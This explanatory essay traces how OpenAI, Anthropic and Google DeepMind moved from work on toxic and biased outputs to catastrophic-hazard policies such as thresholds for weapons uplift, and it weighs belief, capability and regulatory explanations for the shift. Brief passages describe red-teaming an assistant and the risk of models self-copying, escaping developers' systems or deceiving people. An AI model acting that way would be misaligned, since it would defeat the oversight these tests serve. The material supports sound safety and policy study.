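# Why AI developers turned to catastrophic hazards: existential-risk influence or regulatory strategy

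## What changed in AI developers' safety priorities between 2022 and 2024?

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions, write prose and produce code. The few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are known as frontier developers. In the early 2020s, governments left these companies a good deal of freedom to decide which dangers to test for before releasing a model and how to respond to bad results.

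In 2022, the published safety work of both companies dealt mainly with models that insulted people, repeated prejudices or produced misleading text. By the end of 2023, both had adopted policies focused on rarer and far larger dangers: help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks, and models that act outside human control. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed in 2024. People disagree about the causes of this shift, the catastrophic-hazard turn, but much less about its content, because the companies published documents before and after it.

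### The worries of 2022

Anthropic used red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults, to test its models. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to make an AI assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and collected 38,961 attacks. At every turn the assistant produced two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model to score replies for harmlessness, then used the scores to steer the assistant towards safer answers. They considered "harmful" too subjective to define, so they left the judgement to the workers.

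Reviewers then sorted 1,000 of the attacks by topic. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, non-violent misconduct such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Some workers asked for bomb-making instructions or a way to make methamphetamine, but the researchers had no clear way to tell how dangerous the answers were, because judging them takes knowledge of weapons or chemistry that the workers may not have had. A model could therefore have given real help with a weapon without anyone noticing. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in specialist organisations for such topics.

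By March 2022, OpenAI had sold access to its model GPT-3 for almost two years. In a blog post that month, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), staff explained that they had first prepared for misleading political content from GPT-3 and for malware from Codex, a model that writes code. They later stopped hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3, often in ways they had not expected, such as spam for dubious medical products and the acting out of racist fantasies. The company built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to catch erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It also worried about the effect on jobs, but the post does not mention biological or chemical weapons.

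Neither document specified a point at which any of these harms would require the developer to stop. OpenAI described analysing risks before a release, starting with few users and reviewing incidents afterwards, but it named no level of ability at which it would have to withhold a model. Anthropic used hateful replies as training data.

OpenAI had already voiced the larger fear, though. In the same post, it quoted its 2018 charter, which warns of a race to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) "without time for adequate safety precautions". The rules for releasing a product did not yet address that concern.

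### The White House commitments of July 2023

Sixteen months later, in July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that together covered both kinds of harm. A second round in September brought the number of companies to fifteen, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of whether the signers kept their commitments.

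The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to red-team their models, to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They would also reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. In the red-teaming they would give "significant attention" to five areas:

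- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to design or acquire
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- the effects of connecting models to tools and other systems, including control of physical equipment
- the capacity of models to copy themselves
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

Bias comes last in that list, but the rest of the text does not neglect it. The pledge on public reporting covers fairness and bias, and the pledge on research puts bias, discrimination and privacy first. The commitments were also weak. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. They also set no test result, for weapons or for bias, that would require a company to withhold a model from the public.

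### Uplift and thresholds

The policies the companies wrote next do contain such results, and they depend on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with other tools such as a search engine.

In a hypothetical trial, 100 people with no scientific training try to plan a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure. Fifty may use a search engine and textbooks, and 5 of them succeed. The other 50 may also use an AI model, and 15 succeed. The success rate is 10% without the model and 30% with it, so the model's uplift is 20 percentage points. If 45 of 50 trained biologists succeeded without the model and 46 of 50 with it, the uplift for them would be only 2 percentage points. A model that recites a page from a library book may look alarming but provide no uplift.

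The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes similar tests for biological attacks, in which novices work through a series of simulated steps with and without a model. Developers apply the idea mainly to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a company's own policy calls for stronger safeguards.

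### Anthropic's biological-weapons threshold

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Its commitments covered only catastrophic risks, meaning devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic thought this could happen either if people misused a model for CBRN or cyber attacks, or if a model began to copy itself and operate on its own.

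Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on the numbered biosafety levels used by laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A chess program is ASL-1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, which covers models that may offer some weapons information a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be of practical use. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of self-copying. Among the misuse risks, Anthropic chose to work on biological weapons first.

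Suppose that a successor to Claude 2 is halfway through training. Under the 2023 rules the biological threshold would work as follows.

1. Anthropic tests the model each time its effective compute (the computation that goes into training, adjusted for better methods) grows fourfold, and also every three months. It sets the tests to trip somewhat below the level of ability that it actually fears.
2. A test trips. If the ASL-3 security measures are ready, Anthropic activates them and carries on training. These measures mostly protect the weights from theft, since a terrorist group with a stolen copy could strip out its safeguards. If the measures are not ready, training pauses.
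3. During the pause, staff work out whether the alarm was false. If so, they write better tests, amend the policy and resume. If the model really is close to ASL-3, training stays paused until the security measures exist. If it has already passed the threshold, they lock down the weights at once, and senior executives consider deleting them.
4. Before anyone may use the finished model, leading specialists spend dozens of hours trying to get seriously useful weapons help out of it with all its safeguards switched on. They have to fail.

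This is a different kind of rule from anything in the 2022 documents, because a bad result can halt the company's main business.

The word "substantially" leaves the threshold unclear. Anthropic set a numerical test for self-copying, success on half of a list of set tasks, but for biology it had only a plan to develop tests with outside experts. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) also objected to thresholds that compare risk with a baseline. Tripling a one-in-a-million chance and tripling a one-in-a-hundred chance are the same relative increase, and since studies disagree about the baseline, a company could choose the baseline that suits it. They preferred a threshold set as a fixed yearly probability. They noted that other industries set the maximum for accidents that kill a thousand people or more somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 10 billion a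 year, and they thought Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than that.

Experience has partly supported the critics. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that fixed capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its newer models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not establish that the risk is high. Despite this uncertainty, Anthropic had activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution.

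### OpenAI's four tracked risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out on 18 December 2023. The definition of catastrophe is close to Anthropic's: hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people. OpenAI explicitly counted existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, as part of it. The company undertook to track cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy, and to grade each from low to critical, both before and after adding safeguards. The grade after safeguards decides what may happen to the model. For CBRN the scale runs like this:

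| Grade | What the model can do | What follows if safeguards do not lower the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives information about as useful as a textbook or search engine | OpenAI may release it |
| Medium | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | OpenAI may release it |
| High | Lets an expert develop a new kind of threat, or lets someone with basic training create a threat | No release, though development may continue |
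| Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone create a known one, or completes the whole engineering process without people | No further development, apart from work that improves safety |

Every row in the table involves uplift. The rows differ mostly in who gains the ability and how bad the resulting weapon could be.

Compared with OpenAI's post from the year before, the list of tracked risks gave some concerns higher priority but not others. OpenAI expanded malware into a cybersecurity category. Influence operations, its leading worry about misuse in earlier years, became the persuasion category, with a "high" rating for a model that could sway opinion across a whole country. Hate speech, harassment and erotic content got no category. A later revision, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, removed persuasion from the framework and left it to usage rules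 and investigations of misuse.

Both companies have rewritten their policies several times and still use them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

### A change of priority, not an abandonment

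None of this means the companies gave up their older work. Anthropic called its policy "complementary" to its efforts on misinformation, bias and toxicity, and even the ASL-2 rules require a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, and software that detects abuse. OpenAI described its framework as "just one piece" of a wider approach that included reducing bias and hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods confidently. Such statements are easy to make, but the documents contain no budgets or staff numbers that would contradict them.

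The before-and-after comparison also makes the change look somewhat cleaner than it was, because the 2022 documents are a research paper and a blog post, while the 2023 ones are policies, which would be expected to contain more rules. Still, both companies could have written a rule in 2023 that halted a release over discrimination or hate speech, and neither did. They kept working on those harms through ordinary product safeguards, and reserved the power to stop a model for weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and, for a while at OpenAI, mass persuasion.

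There are three main explanations for why AI developers turned to catastrophic hazards. The first is that founders, staff and funders feared AI could end or cripple civilisation, and shaped company policy around that fear. The second is that the companies wanted regulators to focus on speculative dangers rather than on their liability for harm their products were already doing. The third is that models had improved so much by 2023 that it had become practical to test whether they could help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

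## What does each explanation claim, and what would count for or against it?

Something caused the catastrophic-hazard turn if the companies' policies would have looked different without it. Under this definition, the three explanations become four, because the one about regulators combines two explanations that call for different laws.

### Four causal claims

According to the belief explanation, founders, staff and funders already feared existential catastrophe, and that fear determined what the policies covered. The strongest form of this explanation is that they would have written much the same policies even if no lawmaker had taken an interest in AI. On this view, ordinary software executives with the same models would have kept treating bomb recipes as one more kind of harmful output.

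According to the capability explanation, the founders' views hardly mattered. By 2023, models were close enough to giving real help with a weapon or a cyberattack that any competent developer would have had to test for that risk. Ordinary software executives would have adopted the same policies, perhaps a few months later.

According to the diversion explanation, companies sought rules on speculative harms to escape liability for present ones. A legislature that spends more time on engineered pandemics has less time for defamation, discrimination or privacy breaches. On this view, the companies would have had little reason to talk about catastrophe if nobody had threatened them with lawsuits or laws over those present harms.

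According to the barrier explanation, companies wanted rules so costly that start-ups and developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, could not afford to comply. In a June 2023 essay quoted by Fudzilla (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that Big Tech spreads doomsday views because it would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competition. Andreessen invests in AI himself, and Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), cited his remarks among accusations that seem to serve the accuser's own interests. That is a reason to check his claim, but it doesn't make the claim false.

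Diversion and barrier are different strategies, though people often conflate them, and a company pursuing one could undermine the other. A vague law about catastrophes that was cheap to comply with would suit a company that wanted a distraction, but it would keep nobody out of the market. An expensive licence for training large models would keep rivals out, but it would also subject the company that asked for it to inspections. Evidence that a company lobbied for weak rules on catastrophic risk therefore supports the diversion explanation and counts against the barrier one.

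### What counts as regulatory capture

Critics call both strategies regulatory capture. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, although his article on the subject never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He thought industries usually prefer rules to cash subsidies because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, whereas control over entry keeps them out.

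One of his examples comes from the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but just 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Concern for the roads can't explain the difference.

Stigler also thought that researchers should work out the purpose of a law from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, rejected that method, since almost any regulation leaves somebody better off and a search for winners will nearly always find some. They defined capture as regulation that consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To establish it, a critic has to do three things:

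- give an account of the public interest that is specific enough to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted
- show that the industry meant this to happen, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change

This is a demanding standard, and Carpenter and Moss accepted that it would miss some real cases. They thought false accusations were the more common mistake. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of federal railway regulation, because the new commission would in time come to share the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission. According to Carpenter and Moss, it shows only that one interested observer predicted the railways could do so. A leaked email in which an AI executive looks forward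 to friendly regulators would have the same limits as evidence.

Capture can also weaken or remove rules, which Carpenter and Moss called corrosive capture. They mentioned preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, as a favourite method of the George W. Bush administration. The diversion explanation is closer to corrosive capture than to Stigler's kind, because the company benefits when a law on present harms never passes or has no effect.

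Wei and colleagues used a two-part definition that covers both kinds. The policy outcome must be against the public interest, and it must result from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. The diversion explanation is a claim about one of those mechanisms, agenda-setting, which is influence over which problems policymakers consider at all.

None of these definitions fits the turn to catastrophic hazards, because capture happens to governments, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2023 policies were voluntary company documents. If a company wrote its policy to distract lawmakers and failed, the diversion explanation would be right about that company even though no capture took place. And an industry could capture a regulator in 2025 even if it wrote its 2023 policies for unrelated reasons.

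The regulatory explanations therefore also need to show how a company's internal policy would lead to the law it hoped for. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) describes one way this can happen, in which large technology firms present their own internal practices as "best practices" and urge regulators to adopt them, knowing that competitors with different systems or less money will struggle to comply. This is plausible for AI safety policies, though Dickinson opposes most technology-specific lawmaking and his main example is a California privacy law.

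### Bootleggers and Baptists

In the late 1970s, the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government. He expected businesses to welcome his attempts to get rid of the expensive ones, but some wanted to keep them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut for the day.

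The two groups don't have to like each other or even meet. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that lasting social regulation needs both, because the Baptists supply a moral case that politicians can repeat in public and the bootleggers supply money. The Baptists also monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to.

His example of the northern spotted owl shows how much a company can profit from someone else's cause. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices soared, and its first-quarter earnings rose 81% from a year earlier to $86.6 million. The environmentalists sincerely wanted to save the owl, and the figures do not show that Weyerhaeuser brought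 about the restrictions.

Applied to AI, the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory allows the belief and barrier explanations to be true together. A biologist who fears an engineered pandemic and an executive who fears a cheaper competitor can support the same licensing rule, and one company or even one person could have both motives. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen made the bootleggers-and-Baptists comparison in an interview to attack regulation. But the commercial motives of some supporters do not make other supporters wrong about the danger.

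The theory also makes public statements poor evidence of motive. In the disputes that followed the Kyoto climate agreement of 1997, Yandle saw bootleggers "in Baptist costumes" for the first time. American corn growers, for instance, defended a subsidy for ethanol fuel in 1998 by praising its effect on global warming. The details of the rules a group supports are better evidence. Bootleggers will support a ban on Sunday sales but not a ban on Sunday drinking, because they want to sell alcohol with less competition. By the same reasoning, a company that wanted a barrier to competitors should favour requirements it already meets, while one that feared catastrophe should also accept limits on its own next model.

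Yandle's account of pollution law also bears on the diversion explanation. He thought businesses and environmentalists could both prefer federal statutes to the common law, which judges develop through lawsuits. Judges were unpredictable and sometimes shut a polluter down, whereas a statute gave large firms uniform rules and gave campaigners one legislature to lobby instead of fifty. An AI company might prefer statutes for similar reasons, but a statute on biological weapons wouldn't stop someone defamed by a chatbot from suing. Diversion helps the company only if lawmakers have too little time for both subjects, or if the new law also protects it from lawsuits or overrides stricter state laws.

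### Motive, effect and later use

Suppose a company adopts a biological-weapons threshold in 2023 because its founders fear a pandemic. In 2024, its lobbyists notice that the policy makes the company look responsible and cite it when arguing against a bill on discrimination. In 2025, a government makes the threshold law, and two small competitors give up because they cannot afford the tests.

The founders' fear was the motive for the policy. The competitors' departure was an effect of the policy, perhaps one that nobody intended. The lobbyists made opportunistic use of a belief the company already held. Only the fear can explain why the policy appeared in 2023, because the other events came later. But the lobbyists' success might well explain why the company kept the policy or made it more prominent.

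Much of the argument about AI companies moves from one of these to another without justification. Carpenter and Moss criticised a similar inference in a study of American rules on cotton dust. Large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the rules once they had paid to comply, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the rules as an obstacle to newcomers. He may have been right, but rules also survive through inertia or public support, and firms that are glad of an obstacle in hindsight did not necessarily ask for it.

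Opportunism does not require lying. Dickinson describes technology companies winning favourable definitions and exceptions in the California privacy law by giving legislators advice they needed, and he does not accuse anyone of bad faith. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can also promote outsiders whose sincere views already suit them. A funder or a government-affairs department could increase the influence of a real fear of catastrophe in this way. Both the belief explanation and a regulatory one would then be partly right.

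### How to test explanations of a single event

AI developers' turn to catastrophic hazards happened once, at a few companies, so there is no large sample to analyse. Political scientists handle such cases with process tracing, in which they reconstruct the sequence of events and look for evidence that one explanation accounts for better than its rivals. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four kinds of test and illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer.

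An explanation has to pass a hoop test to survive. One suspect in the story owns a possible murder weapon, so he remains a suspect, but plenty of innocent people own such things. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing it weakens the explanation only modestly. For example, somebody drugged the stable boy's curry, which the maid had carried over from Straker's house, so the plot began in Straker's household. Weaker clues, such as the bill for an expensive dress in Straker's pocket, are called straws in the wind. Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest, but it is rare, so investigators usually have to combine several weaker tests to get the same result.

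Both regulatory explanations require that the company's leaders expected new laws or lawsuits when they decided on the policy. Anthropic and OpenAI published their policies after making commitments to the White House, so the publication dates are consistent with these explanations, but earlier drafts or meeting notes could still disprove them. For the belief explanation to hold, people who feared an existential catastrophe must have had authority over the policy, not just jobs at the company. The capability explanation requires that models were dangerous in 2023, or that staff had good reason to think they soon would be.

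A memo, written before the policy, that recommended talking about pandemics to keep lawmakers away from defamation would be strong evidence for diversion. Failing to find one would prove little, because companies seldom publish such memos. An executive's public warning about extinction is weak evidence at best, since a sincere executive and a cynical one might give the same speech.

Collier later endorsed methods that treat these tests as matters of degree. Suppose that nine in ten companies acting from fear would keep their policies after the threat of regulation faded, compared with three in ten of those acting to influence regulators. Someone who thought the two motives equally likely, and then saw a company keep its policy, should now favour fear by three to one. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that only one motive was at work. Zaks, in *Relationships Among Rivals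 (RAR)* (2017), described mutually exclusive explanations as "exceedingly rare" in social science. When two causes can operate together, evidence for one does not necessarily count against the other, so each needs its own tests.

### What each explanation predicts

The table treats each explanation as if it were the main cause. A frontier-risk team tests for catastrophic capabilities or loss of control, and a responsible-AI team works on issues such as fairness and privacy.

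| | Belief | Diversion | Barrier | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Planning starts before lawmakers take an interest and before models are dangerous | Planning follows the threat of lawsuits or laws over present harms | Planning follows the rise of cheaper or open-weight rivals | Planning follows worrying test results or a jump in ability |
| Private statements | Staff express the same fears as in public | Staff discuss catastrophe as a way to distract lawmakers | Staff discuss costs that rivals could not bear | Staff discuss test results and the next model |
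| Order of adoption | Companies with worried founders go first | Companies with the most to lose over present harms go first | Market leaders with closed models go first | Companies with the most capable models go first, whoever runs them |
| Lobbying | For binding rules on catastrophe, even at a cost to the company | For light rules on catastrophe, against liability for present harms | For licences and costly tests, against exemptions for small or open developers | No firm prediction, though any rules should follow tested ability |
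| Staffing | Frontier-risk teams form early and hire people who share the fear | Responsible-AI teams shrink, and frontier-risk work is mostly for show | Legal and compliance teams grow | Biologists and security specialists arrive as models improve |
| Once the threat of regulation recedes | Policies survive, even when they are costly | Policies weaken, unless lawsuits remain a threat | Policies weaken, since they now burden only the company itself | Policies last as long as the tests give cause for concern |

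Some of these predictions separate the explanations much better than others. Early adoption by Anthropic and OpenAI fits both the belief and capability explanations, because both companies had leading models and OpenAI had stated the larger fear in its 2018 charter. A company with equally strong models but no history of stating that fear, or one with worried founders but weak models, would be a more useful case.

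If a company keeps paying for safeguards that its rivals can skip after the threat of regulation recedes, that counts most strongly against the barrier explanation, because the company is putting itself at a disadvantage. It is weaker evidence against the diversion explanation, because courts still hear cases after legislatures lose interest. It does not distinguish between the belief and capability explanations, which both predict that the safeguards will stay. A company might drop its safeguards even if the belief explanation is right, since sincere people sometimes give in to competitors or investors.

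Companies' lobbying requests on particular bills are the best evidence for distinguishing the diversion explanation from the barrier explanation. But a company that fears catastrophe may still oppose a bill on catastrophic risk because it thinks the bill is badly drafted. Staffing is weaker evidence, because a company can dissolve a responsible-AI team to save money or to move its members into product groups.

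Demand from national-security agencies may also have caused the turn. Governments worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks long before language models existed, and their agencies can offer contracts, specialist knowledge and political goodwill. If this demand drove the turn, talks with the agencies should come before the policies, and the policies should cover only dangers the agencies already handled. Testing models for weapons-related dangers should also continue under a government that dislikes regulation, though the explanations based on belief and capability predict that too. The White House commitments and Anthropic's first policy both covered models that copy themselves, which was hardly a traditional concern of weapons specialists, so security agencies are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

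## How did founders and researchers worried about existential risk shape the labs' priorities?

The belief explanation holds only if people who feared an existential catastrophe early on later had a say in company policy, and such people are easy to find. Founders of the leading laboratories wrote about the danger years before they sold chatbots, and a small circle of researchers and funders who shared the worry worked at the companies or sat on their boards. It is harder to show how that worry led to a rule about biological weapons.

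### Fears older than the products

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, four years before Google bought it. In a 2011 interview for the web forum LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and ranked an engineered pathogen a close second. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, also funded research on existential risk.

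Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, compared the same two dangers on his blog in February 2015. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He thought an engineered virus was more likely to appear but less likely to kill everybody.

That May, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought, somebody other than Google should do it first. The message is in the *OpenAI email archives*, which became public mostly through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. By June, Altman was proposing a lab that would treat safety as a "first-class requirement". Five people would govern it, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

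In November 2015, a few weeks before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote in an email, which OpenAI later published, that he planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Researchers' employment contracts would mention the rule. The plan resembles the release rules of 2023, but it included no tests and didn't specify what level of ability would trigger the bylaw. Such a level would have been hard to specify for a technology nobody had built.

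### A funder on OpenAI's board

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided most of the money for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism. That movement tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, and part of it prioritizes existential risks. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended granting OpenAI $30 million over three years, not far below the $38 million that Musk put in during the early years.

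Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) sets out the terms of its grant to OpenAI and the reasoning behind it. Open Philanthropy was openly paying for influence. The grant bought no shares, but it came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, who would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for basic research, analysis of future policy problems, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

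Its argument for funding a developer was roughly that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that only studied the risks, so even a small chance of steering the company could justify a large sum. It also argued that close involvement might make safety work respectable and give researchers a place to build careers.

OpenAI and Open Philanthropy once disagreed about secrecy. OpenAI launched with a promise to spread AI as widely as possible, whereas Open Philanthropy thought developers might have to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse. OpenAI had moved towards that view before the grant, so the grant can't have caused the change.

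Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was about to marry Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, Christiano designed much of the scaling-policy idea, and Karnofsky helped with its wording.

Some people sympathetic to AI safety thought the grant was a bad deal. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI gained more from the endorsement than from the money, because a funder known for worrying about AI was now vouching for it as a safety venture. If he was right, OpenAI and its funder influenced each other.

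There is little evidence of what Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board changed. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, passed on word from Altman that Karnofsky was "irked" by a plan to make OpenAI a for-profit company and might give more money if it stayed a charity. OpenAI created a profit-making company in 2019 anyway, while Karnofsky was still on the board. As a funder worried about existential risk, he had access to OpenAI's leaders, but he apparently could not veto its commercial direction.

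### The departures that created Anthropic

In late 2020 and early 2021 a group of senior staff left OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, and Daniela Amodei, who ran safety and policy. The two founded Anthropic with Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and several others, some of whom had helped to build GPT-3. Dario Amodei has attributed the split to differences over how to develop powerful models and whether he could trust OpenAI's leaders to do it carefully. He has denied that Microsoft's investment was the cause. As a competitor of OpenAI, Anthropic has reason to favor this account, so it deserves only modest weight.

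The early investors are better evidence, because they invested before Anthropic had anything to sell. Tallinn led a $124 million round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Moskovitz told Politico, for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), that he had invested for the same reason he funded charities, to deal with "safety and security issues around transformative AI", and he promised to put any returns back into philanthropy. In 2022 about $500 million more came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then the best-known effective altruist in business.

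By the autumn of 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Open Philanthropy stressed that he had no financial interest in the company. In September, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND and a prominent effective altruist, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy the same month.

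Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. In 2023 he stopped running Open Philanthropy to concentrate on AI. He joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025, and his work there has included its scaling policy.

At Anthropic, people who feared catastrophe ran the company, so they did not need to persuade its management. We can't tell from a family tie or a shared house who decided what, though, and Anthropic soon raised money from other sources. In the same autumn Amazon, which had no history of worrying about extinction, was preparing to invest up to $4 billion, more than thirty times the whole 2021 round.

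### From a research proposal to a company rule

Following an idea is a better way to measure influence. In May 2023, four months before Anthropic's policy, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers already tested models for racial and gender bias, toxicity, truthfulness and copying of copyrighted text. They proposed extending these tests to harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

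They proposed testing whether a model has the abilities to cause such harm and whether it would tend to use them. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons, cyberattacks, deception, manipulation and "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes its developer's systems and pays for its own computers. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it pursued the wrong goals. The developer would test weaker models before a big training run, repeat the tests at intervals during it, and pause if the results were bad enough, which is also the basic structure of Anthropic's rule.

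Ten of the paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Jack Clark, at Anthropic. The rest, including Christiano, came from universities and from bodies such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Staff at three competing companies had agreed on a list of dangers before any of them had a policy. Two months later the White House commitments also named weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying, although the overlap alone doesn't prove that officials took them from this paper. Agreement among researchers wasn't enough to set a company's timetable, since DeepMind supplied nearly half the authors but was the last of the three to publish a policy.

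Shevlane and colleagues wrote mostly about what future models might do. To show that their concern was common, they cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. Yet they knew of very few tests aimed at harm on that scale. The worry came before the measurements, which fits the belief explanation better than the capability one. But they also pointed out that new models kept showing abilities their developers had not foreseen, so they had some technical grounds for starting early.

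Christiano turned testing into a commitment for labs to make. He left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, or ARC. Its evaluations team, ARC Evals, which later became a separate organisation called METR, studied whether models could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems without human help. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explained the idea of such a commitment and came out a week after Anthropic's policy. The team credited Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanked Karnofsky and a colleague, Chris Painter, for help with framing and language.

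The arrangement is much like the one in Anthropic's policy, in which release or further development stops if the protections fall short. ARC Evals wanted the safeguards to prevent even the developer's own staff from getting the AI's help with weapons. METR thought a policy might require an indefinite pause if an AI could cause human extinction.

The scheme was meant to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI and to people who thought it was too early to worry. They could disagree about the danger and still agree to stop if a test found it. Making the pause conditional probably also made the scheme easier for a company with investors to accept, because the company would give up little unless a test found danger.

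Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice". The team's influence probably also explains why the first version of the policy had a numerical threshold for self-copying but none for biological weapons. Self-copying was ARC's speciality, and Anthropic had developed those tests in consultation with Christiano and his colleagues. This evidence, about the strongest in the public record, shows that researchers who feared losing control of AI shaped what Anthropic wrote, but not why the company wanted a policy at all.

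The same documents count against the strongest version of the belief explanation, in which lawmakers made no difference. ARC Evals hoped that voluntary policies would be a testbed for audits, standards and regulation. Anthropic cited government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States as models for its commitments. It told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it had published its policy because it wanted every frontier developer to adopt one. Anyone who feared a catastrophe would want that, since a competitor's model could cause one too, but so would a company that hoped to raise its competitors' costs.

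### Why pandemics came near the top

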